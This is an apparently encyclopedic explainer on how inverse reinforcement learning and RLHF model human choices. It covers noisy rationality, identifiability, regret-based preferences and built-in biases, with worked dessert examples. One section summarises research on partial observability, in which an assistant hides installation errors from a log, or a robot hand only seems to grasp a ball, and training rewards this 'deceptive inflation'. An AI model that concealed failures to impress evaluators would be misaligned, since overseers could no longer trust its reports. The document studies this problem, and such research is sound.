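# The choice of human model in inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

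## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and where the human model enters

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers someone's goals from their behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, a numerical score for what happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised it and gave three algorithms. Value learning is a broader term for any method by which a machine learns what people want, whether from demonstrations, choices between options or other evidence. Economists study almost the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures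 and find that researchers in the two fields independently derived much the same formulas.

Every method in either field needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A woman who buys cake most afternoons may love cake, may be giving in to a temptation she would rather not have, or may be buying it out of habit. Her purchases fit all three explanations. To infer what she wants from them, an observer has to assume a rule that maps a reward function to behaviour. This rule is the human model, which machine-learning papers also call a behavioural model or a planner.

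### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a description of someone acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It has a set of states s, which are the situations the person can be in, a set of actions a, and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s′ once the person takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each step. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9 today. The total along a path, the return, is

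G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the person takes action a in state s. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected return from any state. Most human models use Q∗(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy π for a given reward function R. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R from π, or in practice from a finite record of states and actions, usually with the transitions and the discount rate known.

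Ng and Russell's reason for inferring R rather than simply copying π, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, was that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability matters most. A copied policy covers only the situations the person met, whereas a reward function lets the machine compute a new policy when the situation changes. Rawat and Rust give an economic example. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no guide to what a lower one would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from cars under the existing tax, then calculated how the same drivers would buy and trade under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions.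 On a much larger scale, Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved its measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%.

A reward function can also let the machine do better than the person it learned from. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, generated five deliberately imperfect attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, inferred a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from them, and computed the best controller for that cost. Measured by the original cost function, which the learner was not given, the new controller was at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. This works only because the method treats some of the demonstrator's behaviour as error, and the human model determines which parts.

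How much it matters whether the inferred reward is the true one depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a false reward is good enough for imitation if it helps to reproduce the behaviour. The reward does need to be the true one when the aim is to find out what somebody actually wants.

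### The likelihood is the human model

Ramachandran and Amir put the inference in its cleanest form in 2007. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a person's actions as evidence and update a probability distribution over reward functions by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The prior P(R) holds whatever the observer believes about the reward before watching. If most states probably matter little, a prior that concentrates near zero suits the case. If the person is heading for a goal, it makes more sense to expect a few high rewards and many low ones. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a person with reward R would have behaved as this one did. On the assumption that the person's policy stays fixed over time, it breaks up into one term per observed action:

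P(behaviour | R) = π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × … × π_R(aₖ | sₖ)

Here π_R is the policy that a person with reward R would follow. A human model specifies π_R for every R, so the likelihood is the human model evaluated on the data. The likelihood is the only part of the formula that links behaviour to rewards, because the prior concerns only rewards and the data contain only states and actions.

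Methods that return a single best reward depend on the human model just as much as methods that return a distribution over rewards. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the most popular single-reward method as a loop. The algorithm guesses a reward, computes the policy that the human model implies for it, compares the situations that policy visits with those the demonstrator visited, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. The primer also shows that this is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely.

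### Three standard models

Most of the field uses one of three human models. The oldest is **optimality**, the assumption in Ng and Russell's paper:

π(a | s) > 0 only if a has the highest Q∗(s, a) in state s

The assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally is simple but brittle. If a reward function makes an observed action even slightly worse than an alternative, that action has probability zero under that reward function, so one mistake by the demonstrator is enough to rule out the true reward. In the helicopter experiment, a rival method that looked for a cost function under which the demonstrations were optimal produced a poor controller, because no cost function had an optimal flight path that matched the flawed demonstrations.

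**Noisy rationality**, which papers usually call Boltzmann rationality, allows for slips:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q∗(s, a))

The model gives every action some probability, and better actions a higher one. Ramachandran and Amir describe the parameter β (α in their notation) as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimality. An action's probability depends on how much worse it is than the alternatives, so serious mistakes are rare and minor ones are common.

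**Maximum causal entropy** is a close relative. It grew out of work in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the routes of real drivers, whose choices are noisy. The person maximises expected return plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their actions random (entropy is the standard measure of randomness). The resulting policy is

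π(a | s) ∝ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / α)

where Qsoft replaces the value of the best next action with a softened maximum over all of them, α ln Σ exp(Qsoft/α). In a single isolated choice this is the same as noisy rationality with β = 1/α, and the two come apart only over several steps. A noisily rational person errs today but weighs up today's options as if they would never err again. In the causal entropy model the randomness of later choices enters the valuation now. With α = 1, a future state that offers two actions worth 10 each has a soft value of 10 + ln 2, about 10.69, while a state that offers one action worth 10 and another worth 0 stays at almost exactly 10. The model therefore leans towards situations in which it hardly matters which action one takes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with connections that are easy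 to miss, and they suggest that the model may capture something about people with limited powers of calculation.

Economists derived the causal entropy formula from different assumptions and interpret it differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, the standard economic model has a person who always picks the best option, but whose tastes shift from moment to moment in ways an outsider cannot see. If the shifts follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the outsider observes the same choice probabilities as above. Suppose the cake-buyer takes fruit one afternoon. The usual machine-learning reading is that she slipped, while the economists' reading is that she wanted fruit that day, perhaps after a heavy lunch. The formula and the estimated reward are the same under both readings, so agreeing on a formula can still leave open which actions were mistakes. An assistant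 that accepted the first reading would have reason to swap her fruit for cake, while one that accepted the second would leave it alone.

Reward-learning methods also need a human model when people compare two recorded stretches of behaviour and say which is better. They commonly use the same exponential form as for demonstrations, assuming that the odds of preferring one stretch to the other are the exponential of β times the difference in return.

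### Cake and fruit

Suppose someone chooses between cake and fruit on many afternoons and takes cake nine times in ten. Each choice is a single step with no later consequences, so Q∗ is just the reward. Under noisy rationality, the ratio of the two choice probabilities is

P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β [R(cake) − R(fruit)])

The observed ratio is 9. With β = 1, taking logarithms gives R(cake) − R(fruit) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so the person prefers cake.

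The same behaviour can imply a different preference under a different human model. Suppose that cake on the counter tempts the person regardless of how much they value it, and that this temptation adds 3 to the exponent for cake at the moment of choice. The ratio of 9 now requires R(cake) − R(fruit) + 3 = 2.20, so the difference in reward is −0.80, which means the person prefers fruit even though they usually choose cake.

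In a third model, the person repeats an old habit and chooses cake nine times in ten, whatever the reward. The likelihood is then the same for every reward function, so the posterior equals the prior.

Bayes' theorem can show roughly how strongly the same behaviour favours one reward over another under each human model. Suppose we observe only ten afternoons, on which the person chooses cake nine times and fruit once, and consider two candidate rewards, one that values cake 2.20 more than fruit and one that values fruit 0.80 more than cake.

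| Human model | Inferred R(cake) − R(fruit) | What ten choices do to the odds between the two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality, β = 1 | +2.20 | more than 2,000 to 1 for cake |
| The same, with a temptation bonus of 3 | −0.80 | about 7 to 1 for fruit |
| Habit | anything | no change |
| Optimality | 0 | both candidates excluded |

In the last row, an optimal chooser takes both desserts only if the two are exactly tied, so under strict optimality a single choice of fruit among the choices of cake proves that the person is indifferent between them.

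A piece of behaviour constrains the reward to the extent that its probability, under the assumed human model, changes with the reward. Suppose one candidate reward favours cake over fruit by 1 and another favours fruit over cake by 1. Under noisy rationality, one choice of cake multiplies the odds of the first reward against the second by exp(β), which is about 1.1 when β is 0.1, 2.7 when β is 1, and 148 when β is 5. The same choice can therefore be negligible or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on the assumed β.

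One choice can also reveal more about the reward than another. With β = 1 and no temptation, a single choice of cake or fruit shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7. With the temptation bonus of 3 added to cake, choosing cake shifts them by a factor of only 1.1, since a tempted person would probably have taken it either way, while choosing fruit shifts them by 6.6. People judge one another in roughly the same way, treating resistance to a strong pull as good evidence of what someone wants. But this inference depends on first deciding that the pull is a temptation and not part of the reward.

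### What stays open even when the model is right

Some uncertainty about R remains even with a perfect human model and unlimited data. Most of it is harmless if the machine uses the reward in the same environment where it learned it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns the first into the second.

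*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling R, for example, doubles every return without changing any ranking. In the noisy rationality model, β and R appear only as a product, so an observer who does not know β cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

*Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 10 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Walking in adds 9 to the reward. Walking out on the next step subtracts 10, which discounts to 9, so the visit adds nothing overall. Over any long path, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which is the same for all policies. Adding a constant to every reward in a process that never ends is a special case of potential shaping.

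*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose the "dessert of the day" is cake half the time and fruit half the time. A reward of 4 for cake and 0 for fruit averages 2, and so does a reward of 2 for each, so observing when someone orders the dessert of the day cannot show which of these rewards they have.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the human model. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that a noisily rational policy with known β, or a causal entropy policy, determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The reward's scale is no longer ambiguous, because doubling the rewards in the cake example would change the odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, which the observer would notice.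 An optimal policy reveals less. An optimal chooser offered cake, fruit and gravel takes cake every time, which doesn't show that they prefer fruit to gravel. A noisy chooser with the same preferences would sometimes pick the other two, and would pick fruit more often than gravel. Noisy choices are more informative only if the errors follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues warn, in discussing comparisons, that many other kinds of decision noise would not reveal how strong a preference is.

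The restriction to a single environment is serious. In the dessert-of-the-day example, if the kitchen changes so that the dessert is cake nine times in ten, the order is worth 3.6 under the first reward function and still 2 under the second. If the alternative is a biscuit worth 3, the order is the better choice under the first and the biscuit under the second, although the two functions agreed on everything before the change. Skalse and colleagues proved this more generally. If an action's transition probabilities change at all, then for any number one picks, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state, as R(s, a, s′) does.

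In an extreme case given by Rawat and Rust, the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the causal entropy model with α = 1, this reward fits any behaviour. It is the true reward after shaping has added the person's whole plan to it, so each step towards the bakery is rewarded in its own right. If the bakery moves across town, a machine that maximises this reward keeps walking to the old address. It has copied the behaviour and lost the advantage of inferring a reward function. Observing the person in more than one environment helps. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that, if the human model is correct, behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant.

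The disagreement over cake is different because no positive scaling, shaping or redistribution turns one model's ranking into the other's. The noisy model put cake ahead by 2.20, while the temptation model put fruit ahead by 0.80, so they lead to opposite advice even in the kitchen where the observer collected the data. More afternoons of observation would not settle the disagreement, because each model, with its own fitted reward, gives cake a probability of exactly 0.9 (the habit model does so with any reward). Skalse and Abate cite a more general impossibility theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, for learners that try to infer both the human model and the reward from one stream of behaviour.

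In Skalse and Abate's notation, R∗ is the true reward and g is the process by which the person actually acts, so the observer sees the policy g(R∗). The learner assumes some model f and infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R∗). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. In the temptation example, g is choice under temptation and f is noisy rationality. The true difference is −0.80 and the learner reports +2.20, but the model fits the data perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the fit. Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable outside very narrow domains, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Their theorems on sensitivity to misspecification indicate that even a very mild mismatch between f and g can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

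## The case for assuming that people are roughly rational

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour assume that people are roughly rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their departures from the best action look like random noise. Noisy rationality, maximum causal entropy and the economists' model of shifting tastes are all versions of this assumption. Its defenders know that people also make systematic errors, such as procrastinating, but argue that it is still the best model to start from and often the best one to keep.

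Part of the argument is practical. The exponential formula changes smoothly with the reward, so an algorithm can start with a guess at the reward and improve it in small steps. The formula also gives every action some probability, so no single observation can contradict the model outright, and researchers can use almost everything people do as evidence, including careless and inconsistent choices.

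People also understand one another in much this way. Someone who sees a stranger sprint towards a departing bus concludes that the stranger wanted to catch it, without first ruling out that the stranger sprints at random. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that all interpretation depends on such charity. He held that to work out what the speakers of an unknown language mean, we have to presume that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. People can relax the presumption of rationality if, for example, the stranger is drunk, which makes the sprint weaker evidence of what they wanted. Noisy rationality allows for this crudely through β, which an observer can lower for people who choose carelessly.

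### From shopping baskets to the softmax formula

Economists came to the assumption through consumer theory. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory on purchases alone, without treating utility as a psychological quantity. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A, and a consistent shopper will not then buy B when A is affordable. This theory of revealed preference does not allow for variation in choice, so a shopper who buys cake nine afternoons in ten and fruit on the tenth, at unchanged prices, violates it.

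Daniel McFadden made room for her in 1973 by adding a random element to the value of each option, and John Rust extended the idea in 1987 to decisions with later consequences. Economists call the resulting models dynamic discrete choice. As Rawat and Rust explain, the random element solves a statistical problem. An optimal policy almost always prescribes a single action in each state, so two people who do different things in what looks like the same situation would have a joint probability of zero. The hidden shifts in taste described earlier are the economists' answer. The person picks the action with the highest value of

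Q(s, a) + ε(a)

where the shock ε(a) is the shift in taste for action a. With independent extreme value shocks of scale σ, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which machine-learning researchers call the softmax formula.

Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula without any theory of why people vary. They began with averages of features in the demonstrations, such as how many miles of motorway a driver covers per trip. Many policies reproduce the same averages, so they chose the one with the highest causal entropy. This followed a principle the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957, to prefer the distribution that adds the least structure beyond what the data require. The solution has a multiplier for each feature. These multipliers are the weights of a reward function, and the resulting policy has the softmax form. Here the randomness comes from the analyst's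 caution about assuming more than the data support, whereas Ramachandran and Amir, who used a similar formula, treated it as the demonstrator's error.

Economists find the entropy bonus an odd description of human psychology. Rawat and Rust see no reason why people should care how random their own policy is. They point to a 2015 model by Matejka and McKay in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options before choosing, although that model covers only one-off choices.

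The readings differ on how well off people's choices leave them. Suppose σ = 1 and cake is ordinarily worth 2.20 more than fruit to a woman. On the economists' reading, the shock to fruit averages −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, on the afternoons when she takes fruit, and the shock to cake averages −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, on the afternoons when she takes cake. With these shocks added to the ordinary values, the two kinds of afternoon are, on average, equally good for her. If the fruit is an error, she is 2.20 worse off each time she takes it.

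Two fields arrived at the same formula, but this supports the formula less than it may seem to. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists adopted the extreme value distribution, and the assumption that shocks are independent over time, largely because they make the computation manageable. The independence assumption is violated by, for example, a craving that lasts a week.

### What the Google Maps study measured

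Better support comes from prediction. The Google Maps study mentioned earlier, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), treated the world's roads as a decision process with some 200 million states. Most of the 360 million parameters in its reward function are adjustments to individual stretches of road. The study compared this model with a baseline that picks the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

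The 16–24% improvement in "route quality" refers to how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain is for mopeds and scooters, for which Google had data only in a smaller region. The overlap between the recommended and actual routes, a more forgiving measure, rose worldwide from 69.1% to 72.1%.

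The researchers also compared human models on driving in nine metropolitan areas. With the same large reward function, a method that seeks rewards under which the driver's route beats every alternative matched 46.8% of trips. Noisy rationality matched 49.9% and maximum entropy 50.1%. The researchers' hybrid, in which drivers weigh all the possible paths for the next few turns and follow the best one after that, matched 50.3%. They suspect that people do plan in this mixed way. Allowing for noise raised the match rate by about three percentage points, while the exact form of the noise changed it by less than half a point.

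This is a success at predicting routes, but it shows much less about what drivers want, because a reward function that favours a familiar road scores better when drivers take that road out of habit. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, so the app's earlier suggestions probably shaped some of the routes. Before fitting the reward function, the researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, some of which were probably mistakes. They acknowledge that the fitted function will still include some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

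One of their own examples shows that a reward can be useful without representing a preference. The map data wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large bonus. The bonus improved the directions by cancelling the map error, and it doesn't imply that drivers liked the gate.

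### Comparisons and reward-rational choice

The same assumption is part of the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two of a model's answers, an algorithm fits a reward function to their verdicts, and further training pushes the model towards answers with a high reward. Developers have used the method or variants of it on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. The link between reward and verdict is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

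P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

Under noisy rationality with two options and β = 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time when it is worth one point more than the other, and 95% of the time when it is worth three points more.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in 2020 that many other kinds of feedback can be modelled in the same way, which they called reward-rational choice. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) explains that the researcher first specifies the set of options from which the person chose, which may be implicit. A grounding function φ then maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β r(φ(c))), with the reward averaged over behaviours if the option stands for several. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown, and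 φ maps each to itself. For an off switch, the options are to press it or to do nothing.

Suppose stopping a robot is worth 0 and letting it continue is worth either 4 or −4. With β = 1, a person presses the off switch with probability 0.02 if the plan is good and 0.98 if it is bad, so one press multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by about 55. The robot can use this evidence in its later plans as well as stopping the current one. Milli treats physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the state in which people leave a room similarly. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody cares about tidiness, because that person could have left the shoes in a heap.

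The assumption's greatest strength is that one formula lets a machine combine many sorts of evidence. However, much of the human model then lies in which options the person is assumed to have. If the person beside the robot does not know that it has an off switch, their inaction is no evidence about the plan, but it still counts under the formula as 55 to 1 evidence in the plan's favour.

### Summed reward or regret

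People who compare two stretches of behaviour might be judging either what happened in them or how well the agent acted. The standard formula assumes that they add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a stretch is

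V∗(start) − [sum of rewards + V∗(end)]

where V∗(s) is the return that an optimal agent would get from state s onwards.

For example, a van might start five steps from its destination and lose 1 for every step until it arrives. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The regret of driving towards the destination is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of driving away is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer driving towards the destination.

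Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They taught each person a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards given as dollar amounts, so the researchers knew the true reward function. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, including any who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The prediction error (the average negative log-probability of the answers) was 0.69 for coin-flipping, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

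The difference matters less with more data. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, while with fewer, the regret model did so more often. But the researchers had gathered a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without it that model's policies did worse than random driving.

One reason to model human preferences as comparisons of regret rather than summed reward is that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how the sums of equally long stretches compare. The comparisons are the same whether each step's reward is -1 or +1, but an agent that gets +1 per step has an incentive never to reach its goal. Knox and colleagues proved that regret comparisons, given unlimited data, always determine which policies are optimal, and that summed-reward comparisons sometimes do not.

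If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the optimal advantage, Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for all others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this error. On average over next states, the optimal advantage equals the true reward after potential shaping with V∗, so the error does no harm until the environment changes.

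Both sides of this dispute assume that people are roughly rational. Both models use the exponential formula, and the regret model arguably credits people with more competence, since it assumes they can recognise the best action when they see it. The dispute also matters little for a language model that gives a single answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the difference between the two models largely disappears when each comparison covers one step. They expect it to matter when training covers longer sequences of decisions.

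### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

Another difficulty, which arises even for single answers, is that people can judge only what they believe the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the exponential formula but replaces the return of each behaviour with the return the evaluator expects after seeing part of that behaviour. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log.

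In a made-up example, a failed installation is worth −2 and an untouched computer 0. An evaluator who sees an error message knows that the installation failed. One who sees a clean log may think it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or that it failed and hid the error, and so expects a value of −1. At β = 1, an evaluator comparing the two prefers the clean log 73% of the time. If the assistant had hidden a failure, the two outcomes were equally bad, but training rewarded it for hiding the error.

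Lang and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong here. In deceptive inflation, the AI's behaviour leads the evaluator to overestimate it by more than they would overestimate an optimal policy. In overjustification, the AI gives up something of real value to make a better impression, for instance by filling a log with needless detail. They proved that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly optimal, the policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the evaluator is noisily rational. They call this assumption optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

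In economists' terms, standard RLHF assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the facts. The obvious fix is to model those beliefs too. Lang and colleagues showed that if a designer knows what evaluators believe after each observation, the evaluators' comparisons determine the return up to a constant and a remaining ambiguity. This ambiguity vanishes in some cases, but in others it is large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. For example, if a clean log always leaves the evaluator thinking two outcomes equally likely, comparisons can reveal the average value of the two but not the value of either one.

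*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this repair. It describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A designer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and the robot would correctly learn that they wanted it to grasp the ball. Since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a long sequence, Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present.

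They concede that nobody can write down an evaluator's actual features. They propose building a broader model, perhaps from the internal representations of a large AI model, that can express every set of values and verdicts the true model allows. The work is theoretical, and they leave testing this proposal to future research.

Beliefs are easier to recover when the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their chances with different serves, on the safe assumption that the players want to win. Researchers can't start from a similar assumption about people who rate an AI's answers, because the purpose of the training is to learn what those people value.

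### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and tried to change how people answer. They used a version of the same delivery game, and again taught everyone the reward function first. Some groups saw each path's summed reward or regret on the screen, some learned to calculate one of these quantities, and others were only asked a different question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage answers based on summed reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage answers based on regret.

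| Change | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on screen | 39–43 | Yes for both models | Yes for both |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes for both | Regret yes; summed reward got worse |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Summed reward yes; regret no | Yes for both |
| Change the question | 9 | Summed reward yes; regret slightly, not significantly | Yes for both |

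The change in the first row is a proof of concept, since the designer must already know the reward. The other changes would be possible in practice, but the evidence for them comes from groups of nine or ten people. Changing people's answers as intended did not always produce a better reward function. People taught to judge by summed reward did so, but the algorithm then learned less from them, which the researchers attribute to that model's identifiability problems. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

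Another experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would judge each path by how much it improved the vehicle's prospects, including through luck. The only significant shift was towards regret, a measure that ignores luck. Small changes in wording evidently affect people's answers, but not always as intended.

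In a revised version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues connect their results to 2026 work by D'Alonzo and colleagues that treats preference collection as survey design. They also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a machine would learn from them. This supports designing the questions and the human model together. In the delivery game, the researchers supplied the values themselves, so they could be sure they had changed only how people expressed them. When people judge by their own values, instruction might change those values too, and nobody would have a true reward function to check against.

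### A simple model with known faults

Defenders of rough rationality can accept most of this evidence. They reply that every human model is wrong, and that a simple one with well-understood faults may be safer than a detailed one with poorly understood faults. For example, people who know that a robot is learning from them may choose actions that teach it well, even if these earn less reward. A robot could allow for this by assuming that they are teaching, but Milli proved that whenever the person and the robot share a goal, it is more robust to assume that the person simply pursues the reward. In experiments with human data, the teaching assumption was also sensitive to error.

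Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much fitting a single parameter, β, improves reward learning. They first estimated β from the behaviour of real or simulated people pursuing a known reward function, then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward. In simulated grid worlds, where they calibrated β on four known rewards with five pieces of feedback for each, the fitted β gave much better results than the usual default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. It also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases that the model left out, such as short-sightedness, and the researchers report a benefit in a study with real users.

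They also found that overestimating β does far more damage than underestimating it. If a person chooses an option worth 2 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2β), which is 0.14 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 5. An observer who sets β too high can therefore all but rule out the true reward after one mistake. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β, so setting β too low only makes the observer somewhat less confident. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate when no good one is available.

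A lower β makes the observer more cautious, but it cannot reverse a conclusion. The person tempted by cake on the counter really prefers fruit, yet at every positive β the observer concludes that they prefer cake. Calibrating β against a known reward might prevent this error. If the known reward also favours fruit and the person still takes cake, the best-fitting β is zero, and the observer learns to infer nothing from these choices. If the known reward happens to favour cake, temptation leads the person to the rewarded choice, so they look highly competent and the observer becomes confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, Milli proved that a learner who treats a tempted person as simply rational cannot recover the preferences that person had before the temptation arose.

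## The case for building known biases into the model

Lowering β does not let an observer infer the tempted cake-eater's preferences correctly, because her errors all point the same way. Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many systematic errors, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, underestimating how long work will take and acting on false beliefs. Some researchers therefore want the human model to include these biases explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who treats departures from rationality as noise can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

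### Writing a bias into the planning equation

A rational planner can work out the value of each state with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the value of the best action there, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produced a range of biases by changing one part of this equation at a time. Noisy rationality is also a change to one part, since it softens the maximum over actions. The examples in the last column use made-up settings.

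| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Look only h steps ahead | With h = 3, a reward four steps away counts for nothing |
| Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale | With n = 2, the person treats an 80% chance as 94% |
| Optimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | With ω = 1, a fair coin flip between +1 and −1 looks like an 88% chance of winning |
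| Loss aversion | Count a gain of r as ln(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c ln(1 + r) | With c = 2, the person refuses a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 5 |

Hyperbolic discounting is harder to model because it can make people go against their own earlier plans. A reward U that is d steps away counts as U/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 now instead. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 counts as $3.23 and the $110 as $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the $100 when the day comes. The ordinary discount rate γ never causes such a reversal, because each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

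Anyone who plans several steps ahead has to predict their own later choices, and hyperbolic discounters can do this well or badly. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action as

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

where a′ is the action the person expects to take next. A naive person predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as if their future self will weigh the options the way they do today. A sophisticated person predicts a′ using a delay of 0, which is how they really will choose when the moment arrives.

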